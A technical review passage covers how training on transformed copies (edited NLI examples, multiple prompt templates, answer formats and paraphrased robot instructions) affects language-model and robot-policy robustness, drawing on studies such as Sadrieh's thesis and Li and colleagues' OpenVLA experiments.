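The researchers attribute the mixed results to faulty edits. Some copied the input unchanged, and others added a "not" without producing the intended label. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) addressed such failures by giving the editing model feedback and letting it try again. With this method, up to 83% of a 7-billion-parameter model's edits to SNLI hypotheses changed a BERT classifier's prediction, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. They report that adding the edits to the training data improved accuracy on both original and human-edited examples, and that better edits gave larger gains. But an edit can change a classifier's prediction without changing the true label, and training on such an edit teaches the model an error.

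None of these studies trained a current large model on label-changing edits and then tested it on unseen types of edit, so it is unclear whether such models would also neglect unedited features. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two commercial models on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared them with the originals.

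| Model | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | Hard unseen datasets, before | Hard unseen datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0 | 92.5 | 64.8 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4 | 92.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |

Both fine-tuned models still did far better on the hard datasets than the best BERT-style model, which scored 48.4 after training on 55 times as many examples. When Stacey and colleagues replaced a small part of the training data with new, more complex examples written by a language model, scores on the hard datasets rose by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, but fell by 1.2 for a third model, Command R. Gemini's improved score of 68.7 was still well below its score before fine-tuning. A developer who tests label-changing edits on a large model therefore needs to compare the result with the untuned model as well as a matched control, since training on the edits could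 beat ordinary fine-tuning and still leave the model less robust than before.

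## Many prompt templates for the same example in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on many tasks, each written as a request with the desired response. Most of the examples come from existing datasets and are turned into requests with a prompt template, which is a fixed piece of text with gaps for the parts of an example. Single-template fine-tuning uses the same template for every example in a dataset. Multi-template fine-tuning also puts each example into other templates, and each extra version is a transformed copy.

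A template's wording can change a model's answer even after training on several templates per dataset. One small model trained this way had to choose what followed from "The girl found a bug in her cereal". It chose "She poured milk in the bowl" when the template contained the question "What's the best option?" and "She lost her appetite" when the template contained a request for the more likely continuation.

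This example comes from *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026) that compares ways of training on many templates. The practice goes back to FLAN and T0, two early instruction-tuned models whose developers wrote several templates by hand for each dataset. Later researchers had language models write the templates, but paid little attention to how training should combine them.

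### Scheduling the versions

Suppose each question has four templates and a batch holds eight prompts.

| Schedule | What one batch contains |
|---|---|
| Single template | Eight questions, always in template A |
| Shuffled | Eight question-and-template pairs drawn at random |
| One template per batch | Eight questions in template A, then the same eight in template B, and so on |
| All versions in one batch | Two questions, each in all four templates |

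The three multi-template schedules use the same prompts and number of steps, and differ only in which prompts share a weight update. In Sadrieh's runs, this difference was smaller than it appears in the table because each update combined several batches from different datasets.

Sadrieh fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the two small models and trained the 8B models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The 48 training datasets covered tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment classification. The 11 test datasets covered tasks absent from training, including natural language inference and commonsense reasoning, and came with their own templates.

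The templates came from PromptSource, a public library of human-written prompts. Sadrieh removed those that changed the task or could not be solved. One such template asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for and expected the reply "other location". Some of the remaining templates for a dataset required different target answers, so the main runs used only the largest group that shared a target. Excluding the ten datasets with fewer than three such templates left 38, with an average of 5.3 templates each.

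### Variance within one example

Researchers often measure sensitivity to templates by the gap in performance between the best and worst templates on a dataset. As with the paraphrased pathology questions, this gap can hide most of the sensitivity, because gains on some examples offset losses on others.

Sadrieh therefore measures variance within each example. If an example has k templates, s₁ to s_k are the scores of the model's answers, and s̄ is their average, the variance is

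v = (1/k) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

When each answer is either right or wrong and a share p is right, this equals p(1 − p). The model above answered the cereal question correctly with four of seven templates, which gives 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25.

An example that the model gets wrong in every template has zero variance, which would wrongly count as robustness. The main measure therefore averages v only over examples that the model solves in at least one template. Sadrieh scores answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the generated answer and the reference, and counts an example as solved at a score of 0.375 out of 1. The average can still improve when the model gets worse, because an example with mixed answers drops out if training makes all its answers wrong.

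Sadrieh also compares the gap between the best and worst templates on a dataset with the average gap within an example. Across models and datasets, 54% of the gap within examples did not show up at the dataset level. The share was highest on datasets such as ANLI, a set of difficult inference problems, where it exceeded 70%. ANLI also has 15 templates, more than most of the others, so a model has more chances to give at least one odd answer to each example.

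### Accuracy and variance on unseen tasks

The first table gives average ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, on the 11 unseen datasets. The single-template row averages three runs, each with a different template. The last four rows are for methods that add a penalty or change how training combines gradients.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 48.2 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 53.6 |
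| Shuffled | 52.2 | 65.8 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| One template per batch | 54.0 | 64.9 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| All versions in one batch | 50.4 | 64.0 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 65.5 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 64.3 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 64.3 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 63.7 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

The second gives the variance within solvable examples, where lower is better.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
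|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.136 | 0.032 |
| Shuffled | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| One template per batch | 0.115 | 0.029 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| All versions in one batch | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
| PPCL | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.143 | 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.033 |

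Plain multi-template data gave the best average score on every model. The simplest schedule, shuffling, won on three of the four. But shuffling lowered the variance by only 9% to 14% on three models and raised it slightly on Qwen 8B. Model size mattered far more, since the 8B models had roughly a quarter of the small models' variance. (Sadrieh advises caution about Qwen 8B, whose output layer was not trained.)

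The same runs look very different on the training tasks. Sadrieh also tested the models on new examples from the training datasets, in templates that the multi-template runs had used. This is the change in variance from single-template to shuffled training in the two tests:

| Model | Training tasks, trained templates | Unseen tasks, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −62% | −11% |
| Llama 8B | −76% | −14% |
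| Qwen 0.6B | −53% | −9% |
| Qwen 8B | −32% | +3% |

So the models learned to ignore differences between templates, but mostly for the tasks and templates they had trained on. A developer who measured robustness only on trained templates would greatly overestimate it.

More templates generally helped, with diminishing returns. On Qwen 0.6B, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 52.1 with one template to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.8 with the full set, which averaged 5.3 templates. Llama 1B improved less smoothly, doing worse with three templates than with two.

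Training on one well-chosen template per dataset was no substitute for training on many. Sadrieh used the shuffled run to find the highest-scoring template for each dataset, then trained new models on only those. Llama 1B scored 44.9, compared with 49.4 for templates picked at random. Qwen 0.6B did better when trained on the worst templates than on the best. The two models had the same best template for only about 30% of datasets, so a template that suits one model may not suit another.

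### When templates pull a weight in opposite directions

Putting all versions of a question in one batch averages their gradients, which set the direction and size of each weight's change. Here is a model with two weights and two templates:

| Gradient | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 4 | 4 | 5.66 |
| Template B | 4 | −2 | 4.47 |
| Plain average | 4 | 1 | 4.12 |

The two templates' gradients have the same sign on the first weight and opposite signs on the second, so half of the weights have a sign conflict. The gradients have an average length of 5.06, but their average has a length of 4.12, so about 19% of the length cancels out.

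Sadrieh measured both quantities in Llama 1B during training. On 57% of the weights, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' length. Conflict was most common in the early layers. In the attention weights, it fell from 71% in the first layer to 58% in the last. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt. This fits the pattern, but Sadrieh did not test it.

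Ordinary noise around a shared direction could account for the 57%. The gradients for different templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If five sets of normally distributed random numbers had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, at least two of the five would differ in sign in two-thirds of the positions. Gradients for different questions probably conflict more, since Kulshreshtha and colleagues found almost no similarity between gradients for different facts.

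### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh adapted two methods that other researchers had developed for combining separately fine-tuned models. Both start from batches that contain all versions of each question and compute a separate gradient for each template. Prompt-TIES then has three steps:

1. In each template's gradient, set the smallest 20% of entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
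3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of entries instead of the smallest ones and multiplies the rest by 1.25 to compensate. The other steps are the same.

In the toy example, without the trimming, the merged gradient is 4 for both weights. For the second weight, the merge uses template A's value because 4 is larger than 2, and discards template B's. This restores the lost length, but it doesn't find a change that suits both templates. It is not obvious why that should make the model's answers to the two templates agree.

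Yet Prompt-TIES did make the small models' answers steadier. Compared with plain averaging on the same batches, it cut the variance by 44% on Llama 1B and 50% on Qwen 0.6B. Average scores fell by about half a point. On the 8B models, the variance fell by 23% for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen. Sadrieh's explanation is that LoRA updates do not share a set of coordinates, so merging them weight by weight works poorly.

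The measured gain also depends on the scoring. If an example counts as solvable only when some template produces a perfect answer, the two reductions shrink to 25% and 35%. When Sadrieh instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the listed answers, without having them write anything, the reductions were only 11% and 2%. Sadrieh reasonably prefers the written-answer test because deployed models write their answers. But the smaller reductions suggest that merging may have steadied how the models wrote answers more than which answers they favored.

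A comparison on six commonsense questions is also less persuasive than it seems, because Sadrieh picked the questions on which Llama 1B trained on shuffled templates varied most. Almost any other model would have looked steadier on them. The shuffled model gave 20 correct answers out of 42. The version trained with Prompt-TIES gave 29, and on four of the six questions it gave the same answer in every template. On one of those four, it was wrong every time, which removes that question from the variance measure.

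Sadrieh also thinks gradient conflict explains why putting all versions of a question in one batch gave lower scores than shuffling. The merging results count against this explanation, because reducing the conflict did not recover the lost accuracy on most models. A simpler explanation is that these batches contained fewer distinct questions. In image training, Fort and colleagues found that including several versions of an image in each batch could help even at a fixed batch size, so the best arrangement may depend on how much each version adds.

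### Penalizing differences between wordings

PPCL and CoIN add a term to the loss that compares the versions of a question directly. PPCL (short for Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning) is a consistency penalty on the model's outputs. For two versions with output distributions p and q and midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sadrieh averaged this over all pairs of templates for each question.

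Compared with training on the same batches without the penalty, PPCL raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three models and lowered it by 3.6 points on Qwen 0.6B. It cut the variance by 34% on Llama 8B but increased it on the other three models. The penalty may not account for all of these differences, because Sadrieh tuned the learning rate separately for each method. PPCL used twice the standard rate on Llama 8B, where it did best, and a third of the standard rate on Qwen 0.6B, where it did worst.

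The penalty also had little effect on unseen tasks. On Llama 1B, it lowered the divergence between templates from 0.026 to 0.024 on training tasks, but on unseen tasks the divergence was slightly higher with the penalty (0.088) than without it (0.081).

CoIN is a contrastive method, which means it pulls some internal states together and pushes others apart. Let h be the model's internal state for a question, h⁺ its state for the same question in another template, and h⁻ its state for a different question. The added loss is

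−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over two versions of the different question, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the states. One version uses the same template as the original, so the model cannot reduce the loss just by grouping prompts with similar wording.

CoIN reads the internal state at the last token of the target answer, when the answer is already in the text, and it requires the different question to have a different answer. The model may therefore separate the states using the answer alone. This would explain what Sadrieh found in Llama 1B. At the end of the answer, same-question states were more similar than different-question states by 0.78 on the cosine scale, compared with a difference of 0.02 after shuffled training. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer, the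 difference was only 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 after shuffled training.

Sadrieh then applied the loss at the end of the prompt instead, which raised the difference there to 0.61 on both small models. But the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 1B and 4.4 on Qwen 0.6B, and the variance did not improve. Similar internal states were therefore not enough to make the answers more robust.

CoIN had better results in its original evaluation. According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), CoIN's developers trained on paraphrased instructions and tested on changes that also included typos and random text added at the end. Accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than after ordinary instruction tuning. This is some evidence of transfer to unseen types of transformation, which Sadrieh did not test.

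### Why the training steps were unequal

Sadrieh trained every method for one epoch on the same examples, so the multi-template runs took more steps. Based on the dataset and batch sizes in the thesis, one epoch takes about 1,270 steps with a single template and about 6,900 with the full set of templates. Some of the gain over single-template training could therefore come from longer training, as with noisy copies in linear regression.

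Sadrieh chose not to match the compute, to save computing power, and gives three further reasons. The first is that extra epochs would revisit examples without supplying new gradient information. This is unconvincing, because an example's gradient changes as the weights change, and in Hagiwara's analysis exact duplicates still speed up training. The second and most relevant reason is that initial tests found no gain from longer training, but the thesis gives no figures for them. The third is that earlier work had already found multi-template training to be better, which supports the choice only if those comparisons controlled for training steps.

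Skipping the single-template control also saved little compute. A multi-template run took six to ten hours, and each of the two small models needed one GPU. Control runs of the same length for both models would have taken about 20 GPU-hours at most, compared with 3,000 for the whole project.

Longer training is unlikely to explain all of the results. On Qwen 8B, training with all versions in one batch scored 56.1, while the best single-template run scored 58.5 with less than a fifth of the steps. Longer training also doesn't affect the comparison between merging and plain averaging, since both used the same number of steps. But the gain of 2.4 to 6.3 points from shuffled templates over the average single-template run is best read as an upper limit on the value of template variety.

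### The same number of prompts, in one template or three

Column type annotation offers a better-controlled comparison. A model sees some values from a table column, such as "London" and "Boston", and picks a label such as "Location". In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) trained some models on all the labeled columns of a dataset in one template and others on a third of the columns in three templates, so both training sets had the same number of prompts.

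They then tested the models on the single training template and on two new ones, a clear paraphrase and a rambling, informal version ("It would be cool, I think"). Models trained on all the columns in one template did best on that template, but their performance dropped more on the new ones. For FLAN-UL2, the largest model trained with LoRA, the F1 score varied across the templates by nearly 4 points after training on one template and by 2.3 after training on three. The model trained on three templates had comparable overall performance, although it had seen only a third of the labeled columns.

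The difference was much larger when Meng and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. After training on one template, the F1 score fell by an average of 58 points on the new templates. Training on three templates restored the score on the clear paraphrase to about the level of the trained template and raised the score on the rambling one by 33 points. A developer who fine-tunes a whole model on one fixed prompt therefore risks a large drop in performance if users will phrase it differently.

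Besides varying the wording across the three versions, Meng and colleagues used a different rule for each template to choose which values from the column to show, such as the longest or the shortest. The model therefore saw more of each column's values as well as more templates, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

These results look better than Sadrieh's, probably because the test was easier. The wording was new, but the task and the set of labels were the same as in training. Sadrieh's models had to handle new wordings of new tasks.

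### Held-out templates without labeled data

Hejabi and colleagues' Flip-Flop Consistency method trains a model on many templates without using correct answers. The model answers a question in every template, and if more than half of its answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training target for all versions of the question. A second loss term pulls the output distributions for versions with less confident or minority answers toward those for versions with confident majority answers.

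Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on some prompt templates and tested it on others, using four inference datasets. On three datasets, they trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on 5 others. On the fourth, they trained on 5 and tested on the other 5. Training generally raised both the F1 score and the agreement between the model's answers across held-out templates. Training on 10 templates usually worked better than training on 5, though one dataset got slightly worse with 10. The baseline was the untuned model, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using several templates rather than from training on the task.

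The second loss term seems to have added little. Across 11 datasets, the full method raised the chance that two templates gave the same answer by 11.6 percentage points, while training on the majority answers alone raised it by 11.7. The full method improved F1 slightly more, by 8.9 points compared with 8.4. This fits the mixed results of consistency penalties in Sadrieh's runs.

The method also depends on the majority answer being right. Hejabi and colleagues found small gains in agreement but little or no improvement in F1 on the datasets where the untuned model was weak, such as one where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

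### Changing the answer format

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to each question. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones, with three paraphrases in each format. The target changes, for example from "C" to "penguin", so these are not strictly transformed copies, but they require the same knowledge.

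They trained GLM4-9B and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of its three paraphrases right. The table gives results on new questions in the same four formats.

| Training data | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only, matched in size to the next row | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, the rest multiple choice | 90.4% | 17.0% |
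| All questions in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The second row is a control with the same number of training prompts as the third. Extra multiple-choice training did not change the share of questions solved in all four formats, so longer training does not explain the gain from mixed formats. Rewriting 30% of the questions gave about two-thirds of the improvement from rewriting all of them. The first column is less informative because a model can solve a true-or-false question by guessing.

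Using a larger model helped more than the training did. An untuned 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats. The training also transferred weakly to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where training on all formats raised scores by about one point or less in each of the three formats tested. The multiple-choice control did slightly better on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but worse than the untuned model on open-ended ones.

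### NVIDIA's production recipe

NVIDIA used varied instructions to train Nemotron 3 Nano, one of its open models. In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report that early Nemotron checkpoints' accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on how the prompt was phrased.

The team built a pool of interchangeable introductions and answer-format instructions to place around existing training problems. They started with 50 hand-made combinations of an introduction and an answer format. A language model then wrote variants along six dimensions, including tone, strictness, length and the order of the parts. Each answer format came with a pattern that a program could use to find the answer in a response. Model judges checked that the new instructions still matched this pattern, to avoid mismatches between the requested format and the one used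 for grading.

In the final training mixture, 25% of the prompts used canonical instructions and 75% used varied ones. With a fixed ratio like this, a developer can replace some of the original prompts instead of adding new ones, so the dataset doesn't have to grow. Keeping a quarter in canonical wording also seems sensible, because Meng and colleagues' single-template models kept an advantage on the template they were trained on.

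Greco and colleagues report that variation between prompts fell by roughly half across four benchmarks of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They describe no control run with only canonical prompts, so other changes in training may have contributed. They also do not compare different ratios, so it is unclear whether 75% is better than, say, 50%.

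## Paraphrased instructions for a robot policy, with a control for extra training

A policy is a program that chooses a robot's actions. A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns a camera image and a written instruction into the robot's next movement. Paraphrasing the instructions is an unusually clean test of training on transformed copies, because the target output is a movement and rewording the instruction cannot change its format. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind with a matched control and a check that the policy still used its instructions.

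### Ten sentences for ten tasks

Their main policy was OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that joins an image encoder to the language model Llama 2. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It outputs seven numbers that describe a small movement of the robot's hand. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and represents each bin with one of the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so it writes an action as seven tokens. The training loss covers only those tokens, so a misspelled instruction does not teach the model to write misspellings, whereas it could teach a code model to do so.

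The experiment used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two black bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its position, such as on the stove or next to the ramekin.

Each of the suite's ten tasks has one instruction, and OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned the model for this suite using only those ten instructions. The demonstrations contain about 53,000 steps, so each instruction appeared in roughly 5,300 training examples on average. This is an extreme form of single-template fine-tuning. The standard evaluation uses exactly the same instructions, so a model can score well without learning that any other wording means the same thing.

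The model had fitted those sentences closely. Before any further training, its average training loss on the correct action tokens was 0.0002 with the canonical wording and 2.68 with a paraphrase, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% and 7%.

### 2,000 steps with and without paraphrases

A language model wrote 21 training paraphrases of each instruction, or 210 in all. A third were free rephrasings, a third swapped individual words, and a third changed the sentence structure. Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps with LoRA. Each example kept its image and action, but a randomly chosen paraphrase of its instruction replaced the original. The control used the same training setup with the original instructions.

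The paraphrases replaced the original instructions, so the two runs used the same number of steps and the same compute. With batches of eight, 2,000 steps cover 16,000 examples, less than a third of one pass over the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested each policy in 250 episodes, 25 per task, with the same starting positions for every policy. In each episode of the paraphrase test, the policy followed one randomly chosen paraphrase throughout. The half-replaced variant kept the original instruction in half of the examples. The table gives success rates in percent.

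| Policy | Canonical wording | Paraphrases | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | −38.0 (−44.8 to −31.2) |
| Control, first seed | 82.8 | 50.8 | −32.0 (−38.8 to −25.2) |
| Control, second seed | 80.0 | 43.2 | −36.8 (−44.0 to −29.6) |
| All instructions replaced, first seed | 81.6 | 83.6 | +2.0 (−4.0 to +8.0) |
| All instructions replaced, second seed | 83.2 | 81.2 | −2.0 (−8.0 to +4.0) |
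| Half of the instructions replaced | 82.4 | 78.4 | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.0) |

Paraphrase training removed the loss, and extra training explains very little of the improvement. A more aggressive recipe, with 5,000 steps at five times the learning rate, lowered success with the canonical wording to about 76%, with or without paraphrases.

The intervals treat the ten tasks as fixed, although the effect of a paraphrase varied greatly between tasks. Before further training, paraphrasing left success unchanged on one task and cut it from 80% to 20% on another. The difference between the policies remained clear when Li and colleagues also resampled the tasks, although the intervals widened to [−53.2, −21.6] for the original policy and [−6.0, +10.0] for the first paraphrase-trained policy.

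Replacing every instruction with a paraphrase did no visible harm to performance on the canonical wording. The paraphrase-trained policy scored 1.2 points below the control, well within the noise. Keeping half of the original instructions brought no clear benefit, though there was only one such run. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes replacing the instruction with a paraphrase 80% of the time, so that the model still sees the wording used in evaluation. Keeping some of the original wording may matter more for a model that has not already learned it as thoroughly as OpenVLA had.

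### New wordings and typos

The paraphrases in that test were also in the training data, so Li and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction that the policy had not seen. The first kind was reworded in a more conversational style, with polite phrases and filler words. The second contained typos and irregular capitals, a type of transformation that was not used in training. The table shows how many points each kind of change raised or lowered the success rate.

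| Change to the instruction | Used in training? | Before training | After paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rephrasing | Yes | −38.0 | +2.0 |
| Swapped words | Yes | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| New sentence structure | Yes | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Conversational wording | No | −28.0 | +2.0 |
| Typos and capitals | No | −28.8 | −6.8 |

The benefit carried over fully to the held-out wordings. The control still lost 26.4 points on them, so extra training does not explain the benefit. The second seed gave nearly the same result, with a change of +0.8 points after paraphrase training and −27.6 in the control. However, the same language model wrote both the training and held-out paraphrases, so they may share patterns that human users' instructions lack.

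Paraphrase training removed about three-quarters of the loss from typos. The remaining loss is 6.8 points (interval −13.2 to −0.4). The interval excludes zero, but the loss is not significant after correction for testing five kinds of change. A small weakness to typos probably remains. The improvement is harder to interpret than the one on held-out wordings, because Li and colleagues did not test the control on typos. Some of the misspelled instructions were also reworded, so the training may have helped mainly with the rewording.

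Having only ten tasks makes transfer easier, because the policy just has to recognize which of ten known requests a sentence resembles. Crude methods can often do that. A program that compared three-letter sequences matched 97.1% of the misspelled Spatial instructions and 88.6% of the held-out wordings to the correct original instruction.

### Giving the robot the wrong instruction

A policy that ignored language would also pass both tests, because neither paraphrases nor typos could change its movements. It could even score well if the scene made the task obvious.

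OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), behaves in nearly this way. In the LIBERO-Object suite, the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket. When Li and colleagues named a different item, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the original one in 96.4% of episodes, compared with 98.0% under the correct instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered its success rate by only 1.6 points, but this is weak evidence that it understands language. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports that models' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or meaningless.

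The wrong-instruction probe detects this failure. The policy receives the instruction for another task in the same suite, while the scene and the criterion for success stay the same. A policy that reads the instruction should now fail at the original task. Li and colleagues summarize the result as

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

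Here is the paraphrase-trained OpenVLA beside an imaginary policy that ignores language but succeeds 80% of the time.

| Policy | Canonical wording | Held-out wording | Typos | Wrong instruction | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores language (imaginary) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| OpenVLA after paraphrase training | 81.6% | 83.6% | 74.8% | 2.8% | 97% |

OpenVLA's language share was also 97% before training on the paraphrases, so the paraphrases had not made it ignore its instructions. The share is an upper limit on how much the policy needs its instruction, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy that would have succeeded without one.

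Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Paraphrased instructions lowered the original policy's success by 36.8 points, the control's by 43.6 and the paraphrase-trained policy's by 4.0. Success under a wrong instruction stayed at zero. Paraphrases also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on this suite by 10.4 points. Training on paraphrases eliminated that drop, while the control's success still fell by 10.0 points. Both kinds of further training lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with the canonical wording by about three points.

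The probe's wrong instruction describes an entirely different task, so it cannot show whether the policy still notices small changes in meaning. The audit in which one author rejected about a third of the paraphrases offers some evidence on this, but it is inconclusive. If a rejected paraphrase did change the meaning, a policy that followed it correctly should fail at the original task. On the rejected Spatial paraphrases, the control's success fell by 40.2 points and the paraphrase-trained policy's by only 1.9. Either the author was too strict or the paraphrase-trained policy had learned to overlook real differences.

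The faulty paraphrases do not explain the main result. On the paraphrases that the author accepted, the change was −35.7 points for the original policy, −25.9 for the control and +4.9 for the policy trained on paraphrases.

### Why averaging over paraphrases did not help

Adding a consistency penalty did not measurably improve the success rate, even though the KL divergence between the action probabilities for an original instruction and its paraphrase fell from 6.62 per action token to 0.06. With the penalty, the policy succeeded in 81.6% of episodes with paraphrases and 81.2% with held-out wordings, compared with 83.6% for both after training on paraphrases alone. Training on paraphrases alone had apparently made the actions for the two wordings similar enough that the penalty did not help.

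Li and colleagues also looked for a remedy that needed no training. For language models, sampling several answers and keeping the most common one often improves accuracy. The equivalent for a robot is to rephrase the instruction several ways, query the policy with each version, and carry out the medoid, the action closest to all the others. The medoid is always an action that the policy proposed, whereas averaging a grasp from the left with one from the right could drive the hand into the object.

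| Method, without further training | Success |
|---|---|
| Canonical wording | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Most confident action from three paraphrases | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four sampled actions for one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases and the canonical wording | 68.8% |

None of these methods came close to the score with the canonical wording. The last row is also unrealistic, since a deployed robot has only the user's own phrasing. Even in that row, adding the three paraphrases scored 16.8 points lower than using the canonical wording alone.

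The reason is easiest to see for a plain average. Suppose the action for wording k is a* + bₖ + εₖ, where a* is the right action, bₖ is a systematic error caused by that wording and εₖ is random noise with mean zero. For K wordings with independent noise, the expected squared error of the average action is

‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖²

The noise term shrinks as K grows, but the first term shrinks only if the systematic errors differ enough to cancel. If every paraphrase causes the same error of length 2 and the noise has variance 1, averaging over four queries removes three-quarters of the noise variance but lowers the expected squared error only from 5 to 4.25.

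The results fit this explanation. Sampling several actions for one paraphrase removed some noise and raised success by about ten points, but most of the drop caused by paraphrasing remained. The medoid of four sampled actions for the canonical wording scored 86.4%, so taking a medoid did no harm by itself. The medoid method made no significant difference once the policy had trained on paraphrases.

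For a robot in regular use, training also takes less time overall than querying the policy with several wordings at every decision. The 2,000 steps took less than 40 minutes on one GPU, including the time to save the model, and the resulting policy needs one query per decision. For OpenVLA-OFT, querying four wordings made each decision take three times as long, even when the queries shared some of the computation.

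Another option is to replace the user's sentence with the most similar training instruction. The three-letter method chose the right instruction for 95.5% of the paraphrases across the four suites, but for only 75.7% of the Spatial instructions with a new sentence structure. It also fails whenever a user asks for something that no training instruction covers.

### How far the result extends

All these experiments ran in simulation and used English paraphrases that models from one company wrote and checked. The main comparison used two training seeds, and the comparisons on LIBERO-Goal and OpenVLA-OFT used one each. The paraphrases kept the names of the important objects, and other research suggests that changing those names does the most harm.

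*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 4,092 paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions. Seven policies lost between 22.8 and 51.9 points on it, mostly when a paraphrase renamed an object, such as "range" for "stove". OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points, three times as much as with Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the same tasks. Paraphrases hurt performance in both studies, but the size of the loss depends heavily on which words change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) likewise warns that a score for language robustness depends on how the benchmark's designers altered the instructions.

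Kim and colleagues did not test training on paraphrases, because machine-written ones might have overlapped with their test. They compared two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on four times as many tasks as the other. The version trained on more tasks lost 32.4 points, almost as much as the other. More tasks with one wording each therefore do not seem to substitute for several wordings of the same task, which fits the results with invented biographies in pretraining.

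The best evidence on renamed objects comes from Kurihara and Sunamoto's *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026). They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA policy, with three seeds and the same demonstrations in every run. One task was to pick up the bowl on the wooden cabinet. Policies trained on the original instructions completed 62% to 65% of episodes when the cabinet had a new name in the test, such as "dresser" or "sideboard". Policies trained with varied verbs completed 65% to 70%, and those trained with varied words for the landmarks completed 98% to 100%, although "chest of drawers" was the only synonym for the cabinet in training.

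So the variety has to be in the words that cause the failures. The result covers only one task and four new synonyms. As a side effect, the retrained policy tended to drift toward the cabinet's bowl when the test used a made-up word for the cabinet, completing the task in 20% to 30% of episodes.

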